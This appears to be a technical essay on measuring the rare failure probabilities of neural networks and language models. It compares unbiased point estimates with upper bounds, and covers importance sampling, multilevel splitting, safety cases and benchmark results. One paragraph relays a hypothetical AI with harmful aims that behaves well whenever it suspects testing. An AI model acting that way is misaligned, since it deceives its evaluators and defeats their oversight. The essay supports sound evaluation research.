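# Point Estimates and High-Confidence Upper Bounds for the Failure Probability of Neural Networks

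## The failure probability of a network and two ways to report it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour is determined by numbers fitted to data during training, rather than by hand-written rules. A well-trained network usually does what its developers want, but it occasionally fails. For example, an image classifier might misread a road sign, or a chatbot might explain how to build a bomb. The failure probability, p, is the probability that the network fails when inputs and outputs are drawn from a stated distribution.

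Testers can report the failure probability p of a network in two ways. A point estimate is a single number given as the value of p. Testers usually want the procedure that produces it to be unbiased, meaning that its average result over all possible runs equals p. A high-confidence upper bound is a number b from a procedure that puts b at or above p in at least a stated fraction of its runs, commonly 95%. When a network fails once in a hundred tries, a few thousand tests bring the two numbers close together and the choice between them hardly matters, but when it fails once in a billion tries, they can differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

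A network has no failure probability on its own. It has one relative to an input distribution and a judge. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the definition in a form that fits any network M. Draw an input s from a distribution D, run the network on it, and apply a yes-or-no test C to what comes out:

p = Pr[C(M(s)) = 1], with s drawn from D.

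The test C, or judge, is the rule, classifier or person that decides whether an output is a failure. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, a language model writes text in word-fragments called tokens, and the output is a failure if it contains one particular token that the experimenters chose beforehand. For a more complex failure, such as writing buggy code, Wu and Hilton suggest asking GPT-4, another language model, whether the code has bugs and counting a final YES as a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post from the group where Wu and Hilton did this work, describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions. The judge there is a "catastrophe detector" that flags any action leading to large-scale harm, though the Center says it does not know how to build one.

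A different judge gives a different p. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge that grades each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for harmfulness, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. Moving the cut-off down to 0.5 could only push p up, with no change to the model. (Judges also make mistakes; p as defined takes their verdicts at face value.)

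The input distribution matters just as much. Wu and Hilton built eight artificial distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, and fragments of Python code that end in a colon. A token that is common after one kind of text can be extremely rare after another. The Alignment Research Center applies the same idea to red teams, who try to provoke failures before release. The process a red team uses to generate inputs defines a distribution, and p is then the chance that its next attempt succeeds.

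### Where the randomness comes from

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. When a setting called temperature is 0, the rule always picks the most probable token (the argmax, or "greedy" choice), so the same prompt always gets the same output. At temperature 1, the rule draws a token at random according to the computed probabilities, so the model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on another. Randomness can therefore come from the input, the output, or both.

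Wu and Hilton let only the input vary. Their models produce one token at temperature 0, so a given input either always causes a failure or never does, and p is the probability that an input drawn from D causes one.

Angell and colleagues instead fix a prompt and ask how often the model's randomly sampled answers to it are harmful. They call this the prompt's query-risk.

In ordinary use, people send varied prompts to a model that samples its answers, so both the prompt and the answer are random. Here p is the average query-risk over prompts, weighted by how often each prompt is sent.

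These can be far apart. Suppose a model answers 1,000 equally common questions with a single token each. The harmful token has probability 0.6 on one question and 0.0001 on each of the other 999.

- Random question, temperature 0: the model fails on exactly one question, so p = 0.001.
- Fixed question, random answer: p is 0.6 for the bad question and 0.0001 for any other.
- Random question, random answer: p = (0.6 + 999 × 0.0001) / 1,000, or about 0.0007.

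If we lower the 0.6 to 0.4 and give the remaining 0.6 to a harmless token, the model never fails at temperature 0, so p is exactly zero. When answers are sampled randomly, p is still about 0.0005, but a tester who looked only at greedy outputs would find no failures.

Real models behave this way too. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that its developer had trained to refuse such requests. With greedy output, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. This is p for a request drawn at random from the list and a deterministic reply. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, and 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The 74.0% counts every request whose query-risk was large enough to produce even one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so the overall share of harmful answers could be anywhere from about 7 ×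 10⁻⁵ to 0.74. The choice of randomness also affects comparisons between models. Qwen2.5-7B ties with Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% under greedy output, but after 10,000 samples its figure is 63.9%, ten points lower.

A query-risk also applies only to one exact wording. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated Llama-3.1-8B's query-risk at 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. They then had another model paraphrase the question 25 times, without trying to trick Llama, and the worst paraphrase had a query-risk of 0.28. Reporting the first number as the model's failure probability on that topic would understate the risk of the worst paraphrase by a factor of about two million. Angell and colleagues conclude that evaluations must cover rare events in both inputs and outputs. This seems right, though their experiments and Wu and Hilton's each measure mainly one of the two.

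### Why one in a billion matters

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 2,627 million messages a day on the consumer plans of OpenAI's chatbot in late June 2025. If we round this to 2.5 billion and each message has a 10⁻⁹ chance of a failure, the expected number of failures is 2.5 a day. If failures are also independent, only about 8 days in 100 pass without one. Traffic has probably grown since. Weekly users rose from 700 million in July 2025 to 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report of an interview with an OpenAI executive.

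Whether 2.5 failures a day is tolerable depends on what counts as a failure. A product could still be released if it gave 2.5 rude replies a day. But the Alignment Research Center reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, and for such behaviour even a probability of 10⁻⁹ is far too high. Wu and Hilton point out that ordinary training does little to prevent failures this rare, because a deployed model may receive many more inputs than it saw in training, so a behaviour that never occurred in training can still occur in use. Rare inputs can also become common. Once somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, other people copy it, and the distribution that the testers sampled from no longer matches the inputs the model receives.

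Another reason to care about tiny values of p comes from the Alignment Research Center, which considers an AI system that has harmful aims and behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system would occasionally misjudge its situation and misbehave during testing, so its p on the test distribution would be tiny but still higher than that of a harmless system. Ordinary testing would probably show zero failures for both, but a method that could measure very small probabilities might tell them apart. The argument assumes that the system makes such mistakes and that a judge detects them when they happen.

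### A million tests of a one-in-a-billion failure

Suppose the true p is 10⁻⁹ and a tester can draw at most n = 10⁶ independent samples. The tester applies the judge to each output and divides the number of failures by n. This sample frequency is the most obvious point estimate of p.

The expected number of failures in the test is n × p = 0.001. The probability of finding no failures is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999, so in about 999 runs out of 1,000 the tester reports a frequency of 0. In roughly one run out of 1,000, the tester finds a single failure and reports 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high. (Two or more failures occur about once in two million runs.) The tester can never report the true value of 10⁻⁹, because the smallest nonzero frequency the test can produce is 10⁻⁶.

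The estimate is unbiased all the same. Its average over many runs is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹,

which is p. The procedure is right on average and wrong every single time.

The upper bound is the largest p that would not make the observed result too surprising. At 95% confidence, n samples with no failures give a bound of about 3/n, here 3 × 10⁻⁶. In the rare run with one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Both bounds are valid because p lies below them, but they are loose. The looseness ratio, which is the bound divided by the true value, is 3,000 even with no failures.

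The same test looks almost identical for very different networks:

| True p | Share of million-sample runs that are clean | Estimate after a clean run | 95% bound after a clean run | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 37% | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.9999% | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000,000 |

A reader cannot learn from an estimate of 0 or an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ that p is near 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton criticize the sample mean for the same reason. It is almost always 0 when p is well below 1/n, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The upper bound still has one advantage, which is that it shrinks as the number of samples grows, while an estimate of 0 looks the same after ten samples as after ten million.

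At 2.5 billion messages a day, the network's true failure probability gives an average of 2.5 failures a day. A test run with no failures gives an estimate of zero and an upper bound of 7,500 a day. A tester who happened to see one failure in the run would estimate 2,500 a day.

More samples would help, but compute limits how many can be run. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) through each network for each input distribution to get trustworthy values of p to compare their methods against. They could do this because their networks had between one and four layers. Even with that many samples, an event with p = 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times. The Alignment Research Center notes that billions of samples might not contain any failures when failures are rarer than that.

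### What a safety case asks for

In nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill people, engineers justify a system with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a convincing case that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI. In its version, the safety case argues that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which a regulator sets the maximum risk and the developer must show that the product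 stays under it.

Checking a numerical threshold requires a numerical value of p. Suppose the 0.1% threshold applies to a single day of 2.5 billion messages, and the judge flags only catastrophes. Each message may then have a failure probability of at most about 4 × 10⁻¹³. If a developer tests the network on a million samples and finds no failures, whether it meets the threshold depends on which number goes into the safety case. The point estimate is zero, which would meet any threshold. The upper bound is 3 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds this one by a factor of more than seven million.

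Does a safety case need the estimate or the bound? If it needs the bound, how much can testers tighten it with limited computing power, either by sampling more efficiently or by using knowledge of the network's internals?

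## What an unbiased estimate promises

The million-sample test gives an unbiased estimate of a one-in-a-billion failure probability, but the estimate is wrong in every run. A tester usually has just one run, and "unbiased" means only that the estimates average to the true probability over all possible runs.

An unbiased procedure can still have high variance, which is the average squared difference between its results and their mean. Low variance alone doesn't make a procedure useful, since one that ignores its samples and always reports 0 has zero variance. For rare failures, a more useful measure is the relative standard error, which is the standard error (the square root of the variance) divided by p. A standard error of 10⁻⁷ is negligible when p is 0.01, but it is 100 times p when p is 10⁻⁹. A tester with a single run mostly wants to know how likely that run is to land near p, and none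 of these properties directly gives that probability. For example, a procedure that always reported 1.1 × p would be biased, but testers would prefer it to the million-sample test because its result would always be within 10% of p.

Unbiased estimates are useful when people pool results, because averaging reduces variance but doesn't remove bias. If a thousand machines each run an unbiased test, the average of their results is also unbiased and has a thousandth of the variance. The same applies when a tester estimates the query-risk of many prompts separately and averages the estimates into an overall p.

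The choice of when to stop sampling can also easily make an estimate biased. Suppose a tester samples until the first failure, on sample number k, and reports the sample frequency, 1/k. The average of this estimate is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which for p = 10⁻⁶ is about 14 times the true value, because occasional early failures pull the average up. Waiting for 100 failures before stopping reduces the bias to about 1% of p.

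### The price of plain sampling

Give each sample the value 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not. This value has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n, so the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

For a million samples and p = 10⁻⁹ this is about 32, or 3,200%. Reducing it to 10% takes 100(1 − p)/p samples, or about 100/p when p is small, so a one-in-a-billion failure takes 100 billion samples. Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion samples per input distribution are enough to reach 10% when p is at least about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

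The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester finds. Bai and Lam (2023) show in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* that the width of the usual confidence interval, relative to the estimate, shrinks as one over the square root of that number. A 95% interval is about ±20% with 100 failures and ±2% with 10,000. They also point out that it is circular to see 30 failures, conclude that the expected number, np, is about 30, and therefore trust the normal approximation behind the interval, because that conclusion already relies on a similar approximation.

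Variance can also give a guarantee about a single run. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, use a standard inequality that converts a variance into a limit on the chance of a large error. It requires 2,000/p samples for a 95% chance that the estimate is within 10% of p, while the normal approximation requires about 400/p. The inequality holds for any distribution with the given variance, but it is often very loose.

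### Importance sampling

Importance sampling finds more failures in the same number of samples by drawing from a distribution other than the one that defines p and then correcting for the difference. Let s stand for whatever is random in the test (an input, a sampled answer, or both). Let D(s) be the probability of s under the distribution that defines p, and let F(s) be 1 if the judge counts s as a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester does the following.

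1. Choose a proposal Q, a distribution under which failures are common.
2. Draw n samples s₁, …, sₙ from Q and judge each one.
3. Give each failure the importance weight w(s) = D(s)/Q(s). If Q makes a failure a thousand times more common, it counts for a thousandth.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by n, the number of all samples, harmless ones included.

As a formula, the estimate is

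p̂ = (1/n) × Σ F(sᵢ) w(sᵢ), with each sᵢ drawn from Q.

The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. The average contribution of a sample is

Σ Q(s) × F(s) × D(s)/Q(s) = Σ F(s) × D(s) = p,

where the sums run over all possible s. Q cancels, so the average is right whichever proposal the tester picked. The cancellation needs Q(s) to be above zero for every failure that D can produce. This is the support condition. If Q can never produce some failure, that failure drops out of the sum and the average falls short of p.

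Coin tosses show how much this can save. Suppose the "failure" is at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which has probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Plain sampling would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ rounds of 100 tosses for a 10% relative standard error. Now toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. About 58% of the rounds are failures. A round with exactly 90 heads has weight 0.5¹⁰⁰/(0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰), or about 10⁻¹⁶, and each further head divides the weight by nine. About 510 rounds are enough for the same 10%. (Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use this example too. The probability they print for it, below 10⁻⁴⁵, must be a slip, since even 100 heads in a row has probability 8 × 10⁻³¹.)

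The perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as D does. Every weight would then equal p, and one sample would give the exact answer, but a tester who could compute those weights would already know p. Real proposals fall short, and Chatterjee and Diaconis work out how many samples they need. The number depends on L, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of D's failures from Q, which is the average, over failures as D produces them, of the logarithm of the ratio between a failure's probability among D's failures and its probability under Q. Roughly e^L samples are needed, provided the logarithms do not vary too much from failure to failure. For plain sampling L is ln(1/p), which gives the familiar 1/p. With far fewer samples than e^L, the estimate is very likely to be too low.

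The method also requires the tester to compute D(s) and Q(s) for every failure. This is easy when s is a language model's answer, because the answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Angell and colleagues rely on this when they draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model. A tester who knows the weights only up to a constant factor usually divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The estimate is then biased, but the bias shrinks as n grows.

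### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires a good proposal. Multilevel splitting instead starts from D and approaches the failures in stages. It dates to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, partly because they considered importance sampling a poor fit for high-dimensional inputs.

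Splitting needs a score that measures how close a sample came to failing. For an image classifier, Webb and colleagues take the network's output for the strongest wrong class and subtract its output for the right class. The score is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero when it starts to get the image wrong. The adaptive version of the algorithm, which sets its own levels, goes like this:

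1. Draw N samples from D and score them.
2. Set a level at the score that the best tenth of the samples reach.
3. Discard the samples below that level.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are N samples again.
5. Move every copy by a long series of small random changes, rejecting any change that would take it below the level. The rule for accepting changes is such that, after enough of them, the copies follow D restricted to samples above the level.
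6. Go back to step 2 with the new population, and stop when the level reaches zero.

The estimate of p is the product of the fractions that survived each stage. This works because any rare event is a chain of likelier ones. If L₁, L₂ and so on are the levels,

p = Pr[score ≥ L₁] × Pr[score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[score ≥ 0, given score ≥ the last level before it].

If a tenth of the samples survive each stage, estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine stages. If every stage had N fresh independent samples, each estimated fraction would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × N) = 9/N, and nine stages would add up to about 81/N. So N = 8,100 would give a relative standard error of 10%, for a total of about 73,000 samples, compared with 100 billion for plain sampling. Real runs take more computation because each random move requires running the network again. With the main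 settings of Webb and colleagues, 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per sample at each stage, nine stages take about 90 million network runs, still less than a thousandth of the number needed for plain sampling.

Their first experiment used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 safety properties. Formal verification, which proves whether a violation exists, had already shown that inputs can violate 172 of these properties and cannot violate the other 328. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ samples per property missed 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property instead of 3 minutes, and correctly reported 0 for the other 328. It can report 0 only because Webb and colleagues added a probability cut-off, without which the algorithm would run forever when no failure exists. As a result, it also reports 0 for any real failure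 whose probability is below the cut-off.

They then tested larger image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, and the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. In the collision experiment, they could make this comparison only for probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Within that range, keeping more than a tenth of the samples at each stage introduced a bias, which got worse as the violation got rarer. On the image classifiers, the number of random moves also mattered more for rarer failures, so the estimates could be compared with plain sampling only where bias was least likely.

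The theory covers an idealized form of the algorithm. With fixed levels and fresh independent samples at each stage, the fractions are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, which is p. This argument fails for adaptive levels because they depend on the samples. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that the estimate is still unbiased, however many samples the algorithm discards at each stage. Webb and colleagues note that this result assumes perfect sampling above each level and scores with a continuous distribution. Sampling is imperfect after a finite number of random moves, because a copy still resembles its parent and the population may never reach a group of failures far from all the survivors. The estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, though the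 bias may be small.

The random moves are unnecessary when the process being simulated unfolds in random steps, each depending only on the current state. To replace a discarded path, the algorithm copies a better one up to the point where it crossed the level and simulates the rest with fresh randomness, so the new ending is an exact sample. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that the resulting estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of paths, as long as the algorithm handles tied scores correctly. A language model writing an answer at temperature 1 is a process of this kind, since the text so far determines the probabilities of the next token, but a fixed image with random noise is not. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), a paper on pricing financial derivatives, cautions that a badly chosen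 score leaves the average correct but can make the variance very large.

A tester can also lose the guarantee by sampling from a stand-in for D. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, because text is hard to change in small steps. They have no formula for the true distribution of the activations, so they fit a standard bell-shaped curve with heavy tails to sampled activations. Ideal splitting would then give an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under the fitted curve. That probability may differ from the true p, and more computing would not reduce the difference. Rare failures depend on the tails of the distribution, where there is the least data to fit. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified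 bounds.

### A failure mode that the proposal almost misses

An unbiased procedure can still mislead almost everyone who uses it. Suppose a network fails in two unrelated ways, A and B. A red team has discovered A and built a proposal distribution around it, but nobody has noticed B, which is a hundred times more common.

| | Probability under D | Probability under Q | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
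| Mode A | 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mode B | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |

For simplicity, all failures within a mode have the same weight. The true p is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. Q can produce both modes, so the support condition holds and the estimate is unbiased.

The tester draws 10,000 samples from Q. The chance that none of them lands in mode B is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000, or about 0.999. So in about 999 runs out of 1,000, the tester finds about 5,000 failures, all in mode A, and reports an estimate of 5,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸/10,000 = 10⁻⁸. The normal-theory 95% interval around this estimate is only ±2%, even though the estimate is about a hundred times too low.

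In the remaining run, one sample lands in mode B. Its weight of 10, divided by 10,000, adds 10⁻³, and the tester reports a failure probability about a thousand times too high. The average over all runs is

0.999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶,

exactly as the proof requires.

A typical run gives the tester no reason for suspicion, because it contains thousands of failures, all with equal weights. The relative standard error computed from the samples is 1%, but the true figure is about 3,100%, because nearly all the variance comes from a failure that the run did not contain. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn of "an inherent unreliability" in using the sample variance to decide whether importance sampling has converged. By their formula, roughly 8 million samples are needed here. Until the sample size is in that range, drawing more samples mostly narrows the interval around the wrong value.

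With 10,000 samples, plain sampling would give an estimate of 0 in 99 runs out of 100. That would be better in one respect, because few people would mistake 0 for a precise measurement.

Now suppose that Q gave mode B a probability of exactly zero. The support condition would fail, and the procedure would be biased, with an average estimate of 10⁻⁸. But 999 runs out of 1,000 would look the same as before, so the tester would almost certainly never see a difference between the biased procedure and the unbiased one.

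Unbiasedness limits how often an estimate can be far too high. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that cannot be negative can exceed k times p in at most one run out of k, since otherwise its average would be above p. The example comes close to this limit, with an estimate 990 times too high in one run out of 1,000. Unbiasedness sets no such limit on estimates that are too low. These are worse for safety, because an underestimate lets a dangerous system through, while an overestimate delays a release.

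Splitting has the same weakness, which specialists call "apparent bias". When Bréhier and colleagues ran their provably unbiased algorithm with different scores, the confidence intervals sometimes failed to overlap unless they did a great many runs. Every score must give the same average, so they use disagreement between two scores as a check that reveals when the tester has not done enough runs. Agreement is weaker evidence that the runs suffice, because both scores may lead away from the same failure mode.

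### When a proposal can ignore a failure mode

The standard defence is to require low variance. Bai and colleagues (2020) do this by giving their proposal a separate component for every region of failures, because a sample that lands in a region without one may have an enormous weight. A year later, the same four authors argued in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) that this requirement can be too strict. They observe that a huge weight does no harm in an experiment if no sample with that weight is drawn.

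Swapping the true probabilities in the example illustrates their point. Mode A now has probability 10⁻⁶ and mode B only 10⁻⁸, and Q reaches mode B with probability 10⁻¹⁵. A failure in mode B would have a weight of ten million. The relative variance of a single sample is about 10¹¹, which is 100,000 times worse than plain sampling, so the proposal is very poor by the usual standard. But the chance of meeting mode B in 10,000 samples is 10⁻¹¹, so practically every run gives an estimate within 2% of 10⁻⁶, and the true failure probability is only 1% above 10⁻⁶.

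Bai and colleagues therefore drop variance as the criterion and ask directly for a high probability of landing close to p with a moderate number of samples. They call this probabilistic efficiency. Divide the failures into a part that the proposal covers, with probability p₁, and a part that it ignores, with probability p₂. Let q₂ be the chance that one sample from Q lands in the ignored part, and let v be the relative variance of a single sample when only covered failures count. They prove that, with probability at least 95%, the relative error is no more than

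√(v / (n × (0.05 − n × q₂))) + p₂/p.

In the swapped example, v is 1 and the formula gives about 5.5%. In the original example, p₂/p alone is 0.99 and the total is above 100%. That guarantees nothing, since even an estimate of 0 is only 100% off.

The argument assumes that the ignored modes hold a negligible share of p and that the samples almost never hit them. The second assumption limits n. With an ordinary low-variance estimator, a tester can always draw more samples, but here more samples will eventually include some from the ignored modes, which have huge weights.

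Bai and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They added random noise to all 784 pixels of one image and estimated how often this changed the network's answer. Failures occur in many regions, and a week of computing located only the 100 most important. Proposals aimed at a single region gave nearly the same estimates as proposals aimed at 41, and both agreed with plain sampling where it could be used. However, at three of four noise levels, nominal 95% confidence intervals from the single-region proposal contained the reference value only 87 to 89% of the time.

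The assumptions were also hard to confirm. With the most natural dividing line, the ignored part contained about a fifth of p, and practically every run hit it. The assumptions held only after Bai and colleagues drew the line elsewhere. The theorem allows any dividing line, but a tester could not easily check the assumptions in advance.

The noise in the paper was Gaussian and the network was small and piecewise linear, so an exact search could find the likeliest failure first and then continue in decreasing order of likelihood. Any single failure it had not yet reached was less likely than the ones it had found. Most testers lack this advantage. A red team does not find failures in order of likelihood, so finding mode A first does not show that it is more common than a mode found later.

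Bai and colleagues give their own warning example. In it, failure means that a normally distributed quantity lies more than 4 standard deviations above its mean or more than 4.04 below it, and the proposal covers only the upper side. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss the lower side, so the estimate comes out 46% too low. In another of their tests, with two equally likely kinds of failure and a proposal aimed at one, the estimates were about half the true value and had fairly tight intervals. They consider errors of this size arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is right. They also recommend using their criterion to complement variance, not replace it, and call the older criteria "safer" when a tester can find every important region.

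When p is 10⁻⁹, an error of a factor of two may well be tolerable, but a factor of a hundred probably is not. The size of the error depends on p₂/p, and the samples give almost no information about that ratio as long as none of them lands in the ignored part.

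## How accurate the estimates are on language models

Researchers measure an estimator's error by running it on failures whose probability they already know from brute force. Wu and Hilton built such a benchmark for language models in 2024.

For each pairing of a model (with one, two or four layers) and one of the eight input distributions, the 2³² random inputs gave a reference probability for every token that appeared, out of a vocabulary of 48,262. Wu and Hilton randomly chose 256 target tokens per pairing from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two pairings had fewer than 256 such tokens, so there are 5,926 test cases. Each estimator could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs per test case. With that many runs, plain sampling estimates a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ as 0 more than 99% of the time.

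The reference values contain sampling error too. If a token appears four times, about as often as p = 10⁻⁹ predicts, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. Selecting tokens by a 10⁻⁹ cut-off also biases the reference values upward, because a token must appear at least five times to reach it. A token with p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of appearing that often, and its reference value is then at least 2.3 times its true probability.

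Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error of the reference at 48% for p = 10⁻⁹ and 15% for p = 10⁻⁸. In about 22% of the test cases, the reference is based on fewer than 20 appearances. The reference is accurate enough to detect an estimator that is wrong by a factor of 100, but not to rank two estimators that differ by 30% on the rarest tokens.

### Searching for failures and extrapolating to them

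Wu and Hilton tested two importance samplers, which search for inputs that cause the failure. Both use the network's gradient to estimate how replacing an input token would change the target token's score. The independent-token sampler raises the probability of promising tokens at each position separately, so it can miss failures that require a combination of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end. The random-walk sampler changes one token of a complete input at a time and favours inputs on which the target token scores high, so it can find such combinations.

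They also tested two methods that need no failing input. Both run the network on 65,536 ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its internal numbers. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and reads off the chance that the gap closes. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recombines activations:

1. Record the network's last internal activation vector for each of the 65,536 inputs.
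2. Split each vector into its component along one direction that favours the target token, and everything else.
3. Pair every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors. (A sorting trick avoids going through them one by one.)
4. Report the fraction of synthetic vectors that would make the network output the target token.

The estimate is right on average if the two parts are independent, but the construction only makes them uncorrelated, which is weaker. The method needs about 1/√p inputs instead of 1/p when both parts contribute equally to the failure, but it still needs about 1/p when only one part matters.

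Wu and Hilton report squared errors in the logarithm of p, among other scores. Taking the square root and undoing the logarithm turns these into typical factors of error:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombination | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Independent-token sampler | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random-walk sampler | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

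On the largest model, the best method is typically off by a factor of about five, compared with a factor of 14 for using the same well-chosen estimate for every token. The independent-token sampler gets less accurate as the models grow, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens that a linear approximation misses.

The factors in the table understate the error a tester would face. Many of the raw estimates were 0, so Wu and Hilton passed all of them through a formula, ax^c + b, and chose a, b and c to fit the reference values. To prevent overfitting, they left each token out of the fit used to score it, but the fit still needs the true probabilities of many similar failures. Parulekar and Liu point out that a tester facing a real rare failure does not have these probabilities.

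Recombination also stops improving with more samples, while it is still less accurate than the two importance samplers. Its remaining error therefore comes from the independence assumption, not noise. Wu and Hilton still want more work on extrapolation because some failures can't be found by any search. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return 0, but treating the hash as random gives the probability of that output immediately.

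None of these methods guarantees coverage. The independent-token sampler is unbiased before the fit, but the random-walk sampler is only approximately unbiased because it must estimate the constant that turns its weights into probabilities.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

A useful score for rare-event estimates depends on the ratio between the estimate, p̂, and the true probability, p. Wu and Hilton's main score is the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of 0, which is one reason they needed the fit.

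Parulekar and Liu generalize this loss so that raw estimates can be scored, zeros included:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral runs from the true value to the estimate and adds up the distance from the true value, with extra weight near zero. α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives the same loss, 2√m + 2/√m − 4, whether the estimate is m times too high or m times too low. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. With α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu use, an estimate of 0 has a loss of about 30 when p is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when p is 10⁻⁵.

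They scored raw estimates on Wu and Hilton's benchmark and added their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. The table gives average losses, where lower is better, for models with one, two and four layers.

| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk sampler | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| Independent-token sampler | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
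| Recombination | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| Activation splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

The importance samplers, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, now do worst. They often find no failing input for the rarest tokens and return 0, and there is no longer a fit to raise these zeros. Their losses depend heavily on ε, which determines the loss for an estimate of 0. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the recombination code, which improved its results.

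Splitting is better in the column that weights errors in both directions equally, with a near tie on the two-layer model, and recombination is better in the column that weights underestimates more heavily. Parulekar and Liu explain this by the direction of the errors. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while the estimates from splitting centre on the true values but vary more.

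When α is large enough, an estimator that is always too high can have a lower loss than one that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In a small example with ε = 0, estimator A is ten times too high on half the tokens and ten times too low on the other half, while estimator B is twenty times too high on every token. With α = 1.5, A is better, with an average loss of 3.0 per token against 5.4 for B. With α = 2, B is better, with an average loss of 2.0 against 4.1 for A, and almost all of A's loss comes from its underestimates.

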